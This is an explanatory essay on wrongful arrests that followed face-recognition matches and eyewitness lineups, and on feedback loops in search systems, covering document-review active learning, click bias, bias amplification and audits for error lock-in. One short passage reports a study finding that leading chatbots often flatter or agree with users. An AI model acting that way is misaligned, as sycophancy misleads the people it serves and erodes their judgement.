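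She was therefore comparing a poor picture with a photograph, as the analyst had done when the suspect came up as a candidate. Her agreement added a second opinion about the same image, from someone who knew that a search had found a suspect. People are also bad at this task. In one experiment that Kovera cites, people compared ten photographs with a man standing in front of them. When none of the photographs showed him, 38% still picked someone.

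Kovera writes that police had no other specific evidence linking Williams to the theft. The search results also gave them reason to doubt the match, because his current licence photograph had appeared on neither candidate list. A detective who treated the match as a lead would have had to look for other evidence, such as where Williams was that day, before asking anyone to identify him.

The witness in Porcha Woodruff's case was the victim, a man who had given a woman a lift and later lost his car to an armed robber. According to Inquest's *Tech Won't Fix Eyewitness Identification*, the detective asked an analyst to search with an image of a woman who had turned up with the victim's phone after the carjacking. The search returned a photograph of Woodruff. A few days later, the victim picked her from six photographs as the woman he had driven.

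Woodruff's advanced pregnancy was the strongest evidence against the match. Officers could have discovered it with a visit or a few questions before arresting her in front of her children. The lineup also used an older photograph of her, although a newer licence photograph existed. She spent eleven hours in jail, then sued the Detroit police and lost in 2025.

### Two arrests in Florida

The Florida cases became widely known in 2026, years after the Williams and Woodruff arrests had shown the danger. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a grocery store car park and then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through the software, which returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. According to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*, the only other investigative step anyone identified was a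 photo lineup, which police showed to the buyer and his brother. Argueta and colleagues list the case among wrongful arrests in which a witness picked the innocent suspect.

Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. Time cards, which were evidence independent of his appearance, showed that he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Florida before prosecutors dropped the charges. Richardson says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

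The 85% figure may have made the match look stronger than it was. A similarity score isn't the probability that the person is guilty, which also depends on how many people were in the gallery and whether the seller was one of them. If the buyer and his brother both picked Richardson, the same resemblance could have misled them both, as it could any two witnesses who see the same lookalike.

Robert Dillon was arrested after someone tried to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance pictures through facial recognition software, which returned Dillon. Argueta and colleagues include his case in the same list of mistaken lineup choices. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. He also lived and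 worked about that far from Jacksonville Beach, so police could have checked his account at his home and workplace.

Dillon was not convicted, and in June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and others with the help of the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation. The complaint alleges that police let an "error-prone artificial intelligence system" replace an investigation. It also argues that a false match will resemble the culprit, because the system is designed to find people who do, while police choose fillers who resemble the match. These are allegations, but Oriet and Fitzgerald's results support the one about fillers.

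A better lineup could have helped more in Williams's case than in the other three. Replacing the security contractor with an eyewitness would have fixed one serious fault. In the other cases, a careful lineup could still have produced a false identification. Police had a better chance of discovering those mistakes by checking a pregnancy, a time card or an alibi.

### The case for using matches as leads

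The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition is one tool among many and that it would be wrong to assume it decided Richardson's arrest. Sheriff T.K. Waters said of Dillon's case that if an officer offered a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, "I would probably kick you out of my office." His office had run the search in that case, but another department arrested Dillon.

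The sheriff's principle is sound. A match can lead police to evidence they would not have found otherwise. Suppose a match gives the suspect a 10% chance of being the robber, and the detective then obtains his phone's location. If 80% of guilty suspects but only 1% of innocent ones would have their phones near the shop, finding his there raises the probability of guilt to 90%. An identification by the customer would have raised it only to 18%. The phone is better evidence because the software didn't choose the suspect for being near the shop.

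An early check can also clear an innocent person. If the suspect's phone was in another city at the time of the crime and he was carrying it, the detective can drop him before a witness sees his picture. This requires police to look for evidence that could clear the suspect as well as evidence that could implicate him, because a detective who searches only for facts that fit the suspect can make a lead look stronger than it is.

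Some critics think these limits aren't enough. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. The wrongful arrests are strong evidence that some departments don't follow the rule about leads, but we can't tell from them how often searches find the right person or clear someone wrongly suspected. Deciding whether to ban the technology would require those figures and a judgement about surveillance as well as accuracy. It is much easier to argue against using a lineup as the only corroboration, because that argument holds even if most matches are correct.

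### What the rules require

Detroit adopted a directive in 2023 that forbids police to arrest someone based only on a face match and an eyewitness identification. According to Fitzgerald's summary, it also restricts searches to serious crimes, excludes low-quality images and requires police to disclose when the probe and the candidate's photograph were taken. Williams settled his lawsuit against the city in 2024.

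The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which develops guidance for people who compare faces, took a similar position in a draft on investigative leads that was open for public comment until 8 May 2026. Under the draft, agencies should not arrest anyone solely on a lead or use eyewitness identification as the only corroboration. Every result must carry a disclaimer that it "is not a positive identification" and that investigators need to establish any connection to the crime by other means.

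Indiana's stricter law, which took effect in 2026, bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect identified by face recognition unless they have other evidence that the suspect committed the crime. Argueta and colleagues think such a law could have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Psychologists' guidelines recommend more broadly that police have evidence against any suspect before putting that person in a lineup. Inquest notes that some departments have their own rules requiring corroboration first, though it is unclear how often officers obey them.

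Requiring additional evidence before a lineup, as Indiana's rule does, is safer than requiring it only before an arrest. Under a rule like Detroit's, police can hold the lineup first and then look for the additional evidence. By then, the witness may have a lasting memory of an innocent man's face, and the detective may be interpreting every new fact in light of the witness's choice.

A federal ruling in Kentucky concerns arrests with no corroboration. Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail after a face match led police to suspect him of cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to proceed. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge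 Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio hadn't shown a violation of clearly established law. The judge refused him immunity at this stage, but no court has decided whether Osorio's allegations are true. The ruling also leaves open whether a witness's agreement would be enough corroboration. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

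Other courts have given less weight to how a suspect entered the lineup. Rouse found only three appellate decisions that examined face recognition in the more than two decades police have used it. In *Geiger v. State*, a Maryland court held that the software's reliability didn't matter because the prosecution hadn't introduced the match as evidence. In *Lynch v. State*, a Florida court refused relief to a defendant who hadn't received the other faces the search returned. Rouse calls the practice of presenting only the human identification "witness-washing".

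In the New Jersey case of Francisco Arteaga, the appeals court held that the reason he was in a lineup wasn't relevant to whether the procedure was suggestive, but that he was entitled to information about the search. An officer can run a lineup without giving any hints and still show the witness a lookalike, so the jury needs to know about the search to judge how reliable the witness's choice is. Arteaga gained little from the decision. The state argued successfully that New Jersey courts couldn't compel New York police to hand over the records, and he pleaded guilty after nearly four years in jail, despite having an alibi.

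### An order of work

The detective should first treat the man from the candidate list as a possible lead and try to rule him out. The detective may be able to do this without involving the customer, by using work records, travel records and a recent photograph to check where the man was on the day of the robbery and whether he has a tattoo, an injury or some other feature that the robber lacked.

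If he remains a possible suspect, the detective should look for evidence that doesn't depend on his appearance, such as stolen goods, fingerprints, phone records or a payment near the shop. A second photograph of him would still depend on his appearance, as would an acquaintance's statement that he looks like the man in the video. Someone who recognises his voice or knows that he was near the shop would be more useful.

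The detective also has to consider how police built the gallery. If it contains only arrest photographs, nearly everyone the software could have returned has an arrest record, so the suspect's record adds very little evidence against him. If it contains only drivers from one state, his living there adds none. A recent arrest for a robbery with the same unusual method would be more informative, because most people in the gallery wouldn't have one.

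If the detective finds no independent evidence, he should not hold a lineup, because it would use up the first and best test of whether the customer recognizes the suspect. If he finds some, he can arrange a double-blind lineup with a recent photograph of the suspect and fillers who fit both her description and, as far as possible, the camera picture. Nobody should tell her about the face match. The lineup is suitable only if she saw the robber in person, since someone who has watched only the footage can compare images but has no eyewitness memory to test.

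An eyewitness's first answer should stand. Inquest describes a case near St Louis in which a search with a blurry picture had suggested Christopher Gatlin as a suspect. A security guard who had been attacked set aside Gatlin's photograph and chose another man. The detective told him to think about his attackers' characteristics and to cover the tops of the photographs, because one attacker had worn a hat. The guard then picked Gatlin. His first answer was evidence in Gatlin's favour, and he changed it after the detective had rejected it.

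The detective should disclose the search to the prosecutor, to any judge considering a warrant and to the defence. The file should contain the original picture, the candidate list, the reviewers' decisions and a record of who saw the match before the lineup. A warrant application that mentions the customer's identification should also explain that police found the suspect by searching for similar faces, and include any evidence that he was somewhere else.

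## Retraining a search system on what its users selected

An update made during one search normally ends with that search. But if the developer also uses people's choices to retrain the model, one person's mistake can change the results that other people see months later.

The best evidence on this kind of loop comes from legal document review. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large case can involve millions of emails and files. A lawyer who reads 300 documents a day would need about nine years to get through a million, so law firms use software to decide what their lawyers read.

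### Continuous active learning

In continuous active learning, a model ranks the documents, and lawyers read the top ones and label each as relevant or not. The model then retrains on all the labels so far and ranks the remaining documents again. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes a version that needs only one relevant document to start. If the lawyers don't have one, they can write one based on the wording of the request.

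One relevant document isn't enough to train a model, which also needs examples of irrelevant ones. In each round, the program therefore picks 100 random documents, labels them "not relevant" without anyone reading them, and trains the model. Some of these labels will be wrong. If 1% of the collection is relevant, each set of 100 contains one relevant document on average. These errors do little harm because the program removes the 100 documents from the training set after each round and picks new ones for the next.

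In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman had earlier compared this approach with two others on eight review tasks. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents, and fewer than 4% were relevant. They counted how many documents a reviewer had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones.

| How the program chose documents for training | Documents read to find 75% of the relevant ones |
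|---|---|
| The highest-ranked, throughout the review | 4,000 to 18,000 |
| Those the model was least sure about, until training stopped | 5,000 to 18,000 |
| At random, until training stopped | 7,000 to 99,000 |

The last two rows assume that training stopped at the best moment, which the researchers could identify only with hindsight. Stopping at the wrong moment could mean needing many more documents. In one task, the second method needed 7,000 documents at best but 237,000 if training stopped after the first 2,000.

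Learning from the top of the ranking is therefore efficient, but it can fail with a poor starting set. The main tests began with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. When the researchers began with 1,000 random documents instead, seven of the eight tasks needed about the same effort or slightly more. In the eighth, only two of the random documents were relevant, and the reviewer had to read 637,000 of the 723,537 documents, compared with 6,000 when starting from the keyword search.

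*Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review* (2019) found that a popular form of active learning quickly identified useful training documents but became less effective as the review went on. The paper suggests switching to a different strategy after the start.

Giving people more control over the selection doesn't necessarily help. Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest (2017), in *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, discuss a 2016 evaluation in which a fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two methods that let people help choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. Each score is the point at which the share of relevant documents found equals the share of selected documents that were relevant. The paper also considers how far other differences between the methods might explain the gap.

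### Could the model miss a whole topic?

A model that learns from its own top results might keep finding one kind of relevant document and never show the lawyers other kinds. For this reason, some lawyers have argued for choosing training documents at random.

Cormack and Grossman reply that random training can produce the same blind spot. They imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, with a 37% chance that none of them is relevant. The model might then learn that spreadsheets are never relevant. If the lawyers instead search for a relevant spreadsheet and label it, the training set will include at least one.

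Cormack and Grossman (2015) also tested the worry directly in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*. They ran simulated reviews of requests that covered several subtopics, and continuous active learning found a high share of the relevant documents for each one. A likely reason is that once the lawyers have read every email that closely matches their first example, less similar documents move to the top of the ranking.

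This is good evidence that the machine route to lock-in is uncommon in document review, but weaker evidence about the human route. In the eight-task comparison, the simulated reviewer made mistakes but always gave the same document the same label. A real lawyer may change her idea of what is relevant after reading several hundred similar emails. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that the order of the documents could affect a real reviewer. They expect the effect to favour their method, because she would see many relevant documents early and similar ones together, but they left this for others to test. Seeing similar documents together could also make her repeat an early mistake.

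Four of the eight tasks have another limitation. They came from real legal matters: three requests from regulators and one subpoena. The researchers counted a document as relevant only if the original review had found it and the reviewing side had handed it over. If that review had missed a whole category of relevant documents, a new method would have received no credit for finding them. For the other four tasks, the researchers avoided this problem by using independent assessors' judgments of a random sample of the collection.

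### Checking what the reviewers missed

Lawyers can't tell from the documents they have found how many relevant ones they have missed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, which Cormack and Grossman describe, lawyers and paralegals ran searches for 51 requests and stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. About 80% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, so the results looked good throughout.

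The share of all relevant documents that a review finds is called its recall. To estimate it, someone has to look at documents that the reviewers haven't read. Suppose that lawyers have read 20,000 documents out of 100,000 and marked 8,000 as relevant. They draw a random sample of 2,000 from the 80,000 unread documents and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. That implies 800 missed documents in total:

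recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 800) = 91%

Because the sample is random, the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 87% to 94%. But this range assumes that the lawyers read the sample correctly. They know that the review is almost over and that the sample isn't supposed to contain anything relevant. Suppose a second reviewer, who doesn't know where the documents came from, reads the same 2,000 and finds 60 relevant ones:

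recall = 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,400) = 77%

Changing the reader has made more difference than sampling error would lead anyone to expect. The second reviewer may have noticed what the others missed, or she may have a broader idea of relevance. To find out, she should also read samples of the documents the lawyers accepted and rejected. If she agrees with 90% of the 8,000 acceptances and finds that 5% of the 12,000 rejections were relevant, recall falls again:

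recall = 7,200 / (7,200 + 600 + 2,400) = 71%

*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of check in a lawsuit over the failure of an Irish insurance company. Ten barristers reviewed 169,000 documents with a continuous active learning tool and with a leading commercial rival. For six of the document requests, an independent reviewer then made a full blind check, using samples of accepted, rejected and unread documents. For the rival tool, the researchers also estimated recall from unread documents alone, first with the original barristers reading them and then with an independent reader.

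| Request | Continuous active learning, full blind check | Rival tool, full blind check | Rival tool, unread sample, original readers | Rival tool, same sample, independent reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 87% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 56% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 78% | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 59% | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 93% | 55% | 91% | 40% |

When the original barristers read the sample of unopened documents, the resulting estimate overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points on five of the six requests. Having an independent person read the same sample didn't reliably fix this. The estimate fell from 91% to 40% on request 9, but it rose from 67% to 93% on request 7, where the full check found 42%. A blind reader helps most if she checks the reviewers' earlier decisions as well as the documents they never opened.

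Small samples also make the estimates erratic, especially in a very large collection. Suppose the lawyers find 8,000 relevant documents and leave 10 million unread. Even if a sample of 2,000 unread documents contains no relevant ones, the lawyers could still have missed about 15,000, and recall could be as low as 35%.

Two of the paper's five authors, Cormack and Grossman, invented the continuous active learning tool, so they had an interest in the result. The comparison also can't show exactly why their tool did better. In the rival tool's queue, 70% of the documents were the highest-ranked, 20% had middling scores, and 10% were random. O'Halloran and colleagues blame this mixture for wasting the barristers' time and possibly for lowering recall, but the two tools also used different learning algorithms.

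Random exploration works much better when the operator directs it at parts of the collection that the model has rarely selected. In the spreadsheet example, 1,000 of the 1.1 million documents are relevant spreadsheets. If each batch of 200 includes 20 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, the lawyers will find one of these spreadsheets about once in 55 batches, after reading 11,000 documents. If they draw the 20 from spreadsheets alone, they will find one about every five batches.

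If a check finds missed documents, the lawyers should add them to the training set and continue the review. They then need a new random sample for the next check. The retrained model will be unusually good at finding documents like those in the old sample, so reusing that sample would make recall look too high.

### Learning from clicks

Most search engines don't ask anyone to label the results, so their developers often use clicks instead of labels. But people may look at only the first few results. *Query Smarter, Trust Better* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting position bias, in which people click on results because of where they appear instead of how relevant they are. Document review mostly avoids this problem because a lawyer reads every document in her batch.

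Suppose that result A is at the top of the page, where everyone looks, and 10% of people click on it. Result B is further down, where only 20% look, and 4% click on it. A model trained on raw clicks will learn that A is better and keep it at the top, where it will collect more clicks. But among people who saw each result, B did better. The usual correction divides the click rate by the chance that someone saw the result:

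result A: 10% / 100% = 10%

result B: 4% / 20% = 20%

The correction moves B above A, and the operator can then test it. If B appeals to 20% of the people who see it, about 20% should click on it when it is at the top.

Cormack and Grossman used the same arithmetic in the tasks where assessors had judged only a sample of documents. If a document had a one-in-five chance of entering the sample, they counted it five times. The sample's designers had set those chances in advance, but a search engine's operator has to estimate how many people look at each rank, and a poor estimate can reverse the result. In this example, B stays ahead only if fewer than 40% of people look that far down.

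The operator can get a good estimate of how often people look at each position by randomly swapping results in a small share of searches. If 10% of people click an item at the top and 2% click the same item lower down, then about 20% of people look at the lower position. Swapping results is also a form of random exploration, because the operator sees how well lower-ranked items do near the top.

The correction is unreliable for items that few people see. If only 1% of people look at a given rank, each click there counts as 100. Two clicks from 1,000 searches would give a corrected rate of 20%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 72%. An item that nobody sees gets no clicks, so no correction can show whether it is any good.

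Trust in high ranks causes a different error. Suppose that 5% of people want result A and another 5% click on it only because it comes first. Everyone sees the top result, so the correction divides A's 10% click rate by one, leaving it at twice the share of people who want A. Swapping results can expose this error, because if positions differed only in how many people looked, every result's click rate would fall by the same proportion when it moved down. Suppose that 20% of people look at the lower position and nobody clicks there out of trust. A's click rate would fall from 10% to 1%, a tenth of what it was. The rate for result B, which 20% of people want, would fall from 25% to 4%, about a sixth of what it was.

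This matters for face recognition because an analyst may study every face on a candidate list. Everyone on the list is then certain to be seen, so the correction changes nothing, even if she chose the first man partly because he was first. The correction also assumes that the other items on the screen don't affect the choice. The shop worker clicked on number four because the other five faces were worse. Her click showed only that he looked better than five poor alternatives, so a developer who treated it as a sign of a good match would be training the model on a misreading of her choice.

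### How a small bias can grow

A model can also learn a bias unrelated to rank. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it classified new sets as "sad" 65% of the time.

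The bias grew because the answers were unreliable. People were right only about 63% of the time, so the network had trouble learning the difference between sad and happy sets and could improve its score by guessing the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on two artificial sets of labels, both with 53% "sad". Its bias stayed at three percentage points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random.

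Next, 50 new people did the task with the network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with it, they had answered "sad" 50% of the time. By the last of six blocks of trials, their first answers were "sad" 61% of the time. They gave each first answer before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answer.

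Glickman and Sharot repeated the procedure with people in place of the network and found no growth in bias. The difference came partly from the network's stronger bias and partly from what people believed about their partner. People changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but only 11% of the time when another person did. When the researchers described the human partner as an AI, people changed their answer 32% of the time. In the face-matching experiment by Howard and colleagues, however, a label had the same effect whether it came from a computer or a person. How much people defer to software probably depends on the task and on how good they expect the software to be.

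In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that always overestimated made their own estimates too high, while working with an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced them equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. The results support using accurate software, but suggest that asking users whether a system has affected them is a poor way to find out.

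A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. Participants chose the most likely financial manager from six faces, and they picked a white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure hardly changed.

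Glickman and Sharot call the process a feedback loop, but they tested only one cycle. They didn't retrain the network on the second group's more biased answers, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink. They also don't know how long the effect on people lasts.

The conditions for amplification exist in face recognition. The passport reviewers whom White and colleagues tested were wrong about half the time. If a developer trained a model on choices this unreliable, and the reviewers shared even a slight tendency to accept men with a certain kind of face, the model might exaggerate that tendency, though nobody has tested this. Having the model report a probability instead of a yes or no would partly remedy the problem. If the labels were random and 53% of them were "sad", a well-calibrated model would give every set a 53% chance of being sad, which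 would show how little it had learned.

### Narrowing in web and chat search

A person's beliefs can shape web search results even if nobody retrains the model, because the person writes the query. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 experiments on this with 9,906 people. In the first, people rated their beliefs about topics such as caffeine and nuclear energy, then wrote a search term to learn more. Depending on the topic, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned in one direction, as in "caffeine health risks". The terms tended to match people's beliefs, but only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24.

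The search term affected what people believed afterwards. In one experiment, the researchers told 346 students to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks. Answers from ChatGPT 3.5 also shifted people's beliefs in the direction of the question, even though the answers mentioned the opposing view. That model is now very old, and current ones may behave differently.

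Leung and Urminsky tried several remedies. Asking people to search a second time didn't weaken the link between their first beliefs and their final ones, though only 130 people took part in that test. Asking people before the search to imagine how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs worked better, cutting the gap between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.7 points to 0.9 on a seven-point scale.

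Broadening the results required no effort from the user. In one test, a search engine alternated between results for the person's own search term and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In another, a chatbot gave either a narrow answer or one with several points of view. In both tests, the broader results shifted people's beliefs by about half a point, and people found them just as useful and relevant as the narrower ones.

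A shift in belief isn't necessarily an improvement, since the researchers had no correct answer to compare it with. A better test is whether broad results make people's final views depend less on their original ones. In an experiment with 751 people, broad results reduced this dependence modestly. A one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards for people who used their own search term, and 0.55 for those who used a balanced one. Leung and Urminsky also warn that broader results could expose some people to more misinformation and may not help people with strong political views.

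Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed 765 queries from an earlier study in which people tried to check misleading news articles. They found that 46% of the queries came from searches that ended with the person believing the article. These people tended to reuse words from the article's headline, which may lead to other unreliable pages that use the same words. People who recognised the article as misleading made slightly more queries on average (1.8 compared with 1.5), and their later queries returned better sources.

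This seems to conflict with Leung and Urminsky's finding that a second search didn't help. But the people in Elsweiler and colleagues' data chose whether to search again, and those who did may already have been more sceptical. The wording of the second query could matter too, because a query with the same slant as the first will probably return similar pages. The search tips that Elsweiler and colleagues added to the screen had little effect, although people who read the full list of results seemed to write better queries.

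Search habits can also limit how people use a chatbot. In *Trapped by Expectations*, Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025) asked 450 people to research a decision with ChatGPT. Those who were used to search engines kept writing structured queries and rarely changed them. When the answers fell short of their expectations, participants wrote more detailed and varied prompts. People may therefore search more broadly after a disappointing answer than after a satisfying one.

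*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that leading models often flatter or agree with their users. People trusted and preferred these answers, but became less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict. This suggests a risk in retraining a chatbot on the answers users prefer, since their preferences may reward agreement, though the study wasn't about search.

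### Keeping selections apart from confirmed answers

A police department that wants to improve its face-recognition software might send the developer its analysts' past choices. Suppose it sends 1,000. Detectives have investigated 200 of them and found independent evidence that 150 were right and 50 were wrong. If the developer treats all 1,000 as correct matches, at least 50 labels will be wrong, and the model will learn to rank similar lookalikes higher.

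The system should therefore store what the analyst selected separately from what investigators later confirmed. For each choice, it should also record which faces were on the screen, in what order and with what scores. Without these details, nobody can later tell whether the display influenced the choice. The system should store the shop worker's clicks on the closest face as a third category.

As with an arrest, confirmation has to come from evidence that doesn't depend on the person's appearance, so a conviction that relied on the match doesn't count. Otherwise, the file would record a lookalike's arrest as a success, and the software would become more likely to find him again.

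Training only on the 150 confirmed matches is safer but creates its own bias. Detectives probably investigated the most promising candidates, so the confirmed cases may include few poor pictures or unusual faces. The other 800 choices aren't known to be wrong, so the developer shouldn't use them as examples of mistakes. The department can draw a random sample of them and look for independent evidence in each case. If it samples 200 of the 800, each result would count four times because it represents four choices.

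When there is no independent evidence, blind relabelling is the next best option. The department gives a sample of accepted and rejected candidates to new reviewers, who don't see the earlier decisions, ranks or scores. If the reviewers disagree with the original analysts mostly about candidates at the top of the list, rank probably influenced the analysts. If they disagree equally at every rank, careless or difficult comparisons are a more likely cause.

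These reviewers should also be people who haven't worked with the model. An analyst who has used the software for a year may have learned to make the same mistakes it does, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's first experiment, and hiding its scores during the review wouldn't undo that. Adding more reviewers makes the labels less noisy, which should limit how much a model amplifies a bias, but it won't remove a bias that all the reviewers share.

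The developer can shuffle the candidates without involving real suspects by running test searches on photographs of volunteers whose identities are known. These searches show how often analysts pick the wrong person at each rank. They also give the developer correct labels for faces that the current model ranks too low for anyone to choose.

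## Testing whether a system entrenches errors

An auditor can also use test searches with known answers to see whether people recover from a wrong choice, as long as some of the searches start with one. Several parts of the procedure below come from published research, but the random wrong start, the two-by-two comparison built on it and the confidence check are proposals, so an auditor should try them on a small scale first.

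### Why the usual measures miss lock-in

Suppose a quarter of users make a bad first choice. With program A, 70% of users find the target whether they start well or badly. With program B, 85% find it after a good start and 25% after a bad one. Program B's overall success rate is

0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70%

The two programs have the same final accuracy, but a bad start affects the final result only in B. The auditor can't reliably detect this by comparing ordinary sessions that started well with ones that started badly, because people who remember the target poorly are more likely to start badly and also to finish badly, whatever the program does.

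Satisfaction is an even worse guide, because someone who has settled on the wrong face keeps seeing faces that seem to confirm her choice. In the HAIFAI study, the users who were happiest with their reconstructions from memory had produced the worst likenesses.

### What simulated users can't test

Most simulated users are given the target and compare every screen with it afresh. What they see can't change what they are looking for, so tests with them can reveal how the system locks in errors but not how people do.

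Some newer simulators are language models that play a person with a goal. They can seem human without being good testers. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real coding sessions with simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested whether simulated searchers that a classifier found hard to tell from real ones also ranked search systems correctly, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two.

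Simulators may also respond to errors differently from people, and a test of lock-in needs to measure that response. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulators objected less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the model that played the user could shift an AI agent's measured success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

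An auditor who uses simulated users should check that the test can detect a known fault. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as an instruction to approve broken work. Three existing sets of quality checks each caught only five or six of the faults. Their combined scores were higher for the simulators that approved broken work than for the unaltered ones.

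For a face search, the planted fault could be a memory that drifts towards each chosen face:

new remembered face = 0.8 × old remembered face + 0.2 × chosen face

If a simulated witness's target shifts by 20% each round, the original face makes up only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the target after four rounds. If the experiment can't detect the resulting errors, it isn't sensitive enough. The 20% is an invented figure, so only an experiment with people can show how much real memories shift.

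### The misdirected start

The basic method is Cox and colleagues' target testing. The tester gives a user a randomly chosen target and counts how many images she views before finding it. Cox and colleagues kept the target on the screen in their own tests, but they also described a version in which the user sees it briefly and then searches from memory. They weren't ready to try that version, partly because users might forget the target or find images almost identical to it. An audit of a witness system should use the memory version because it needs to include these problems. Participants could watch a short film of a staged theft and return a day or two later to search for the thief.

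The proposed addition randomly assigns each participant to one of two first screens, neither of which includes the thief. The neutral screen has six faces from different parts of the collection. The misdirected screen has one close lookalike and five faces that don't look much like the thief, so most people will pick the lookalike. After that, the program runs normally.

*Interactive Episodic Memory with User Feedback* (2026) deliberately started video searches from wrong clips, including some chosen because their embeddings were closest to the right clip's. An auditor can choose the lookalike face the same way, but should use a different embedding model from the program's and ask a separate group of people to confirm the resemblance. Otherwise, the test may include only faces that this program confuses.

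The auditor should also report how closely the lookalikes resembled the person being sought. In *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition*, Norman, Agarwal and Farid (2023) built lineups from computer-generated faces of 8,000 invented people. One older recognition system chose correctly in 75.5% of lineups when the five lookalikes were the most similar faces available, and in 94.9% when they were less similar. Using generated faces also avoids presenting real people as suspects.

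Suppose 100 people get each start, and each does one search. If 70 find the thief after a neutral start and 40 after a misdirected one, the loss is 30 percentage points. The uncertainty is

standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 100) = 0.067

95% interval = 0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.067, or about 17 to 43 points

The misdirected start clearly did harm, but the experiment is too small to show whether the harm was moderate or severe. If each person did several searches, this formula would make the interval too narrow, because results from the same person tend to be similar.

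The auditor should count everyone by the screen they received, including those who didn't pick the lookalike. People with good memories are probably the most likely to avoid him, so leaving them out would bring back the bias that random assignment removes. If 80 of the 100 picked the lookalike, the loss among those 80 was about 30 / 0.8 = 37.5 points, assuming that merely seeing him didn't harm the other 20.

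Even a good program needs a few rounds to undo a mistake, so a loss doesn't necessarily mean lock-in. The auditor should therefore compare the two groups after each round. If the gap is 30 points after five rounds and 5 points after fifteen, the wrong start mostly delayed the searches. If it is still 30 points after fifteen, many of the searches have probably locked in.

### Is it the display or the person?

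To find the cause, the auditor can repeat the experiment in four versions that combine either adaptive or fixed displays with either one person throughout or a new person each round.

With adaptive displays, each choice affects the next screen as usual. When displays are fixed, every screen after the first comes from an earlier neutral session, so choices can't affect what people see, but the program still updates its ranking after every choice.

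In the fresh-person versions, ten people watch the same film and each makes one choice, so no one has an earlier choice to remember or defend. The program carries its calculations over from one person to the next, but nobody sees the earlier screens or learns what the others picked.

Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) used both kinds of chain in *Gibbs Sampling with People*. Participants adjusted a colour with a slider until it best matched a word such as "lavender", and each answer became the starting point for the next person. In a study of emotional speech, each chain came from a single person. The researchers wanted to learn what ideas people share, so using the two kinds of chain to locate an error is a new application.

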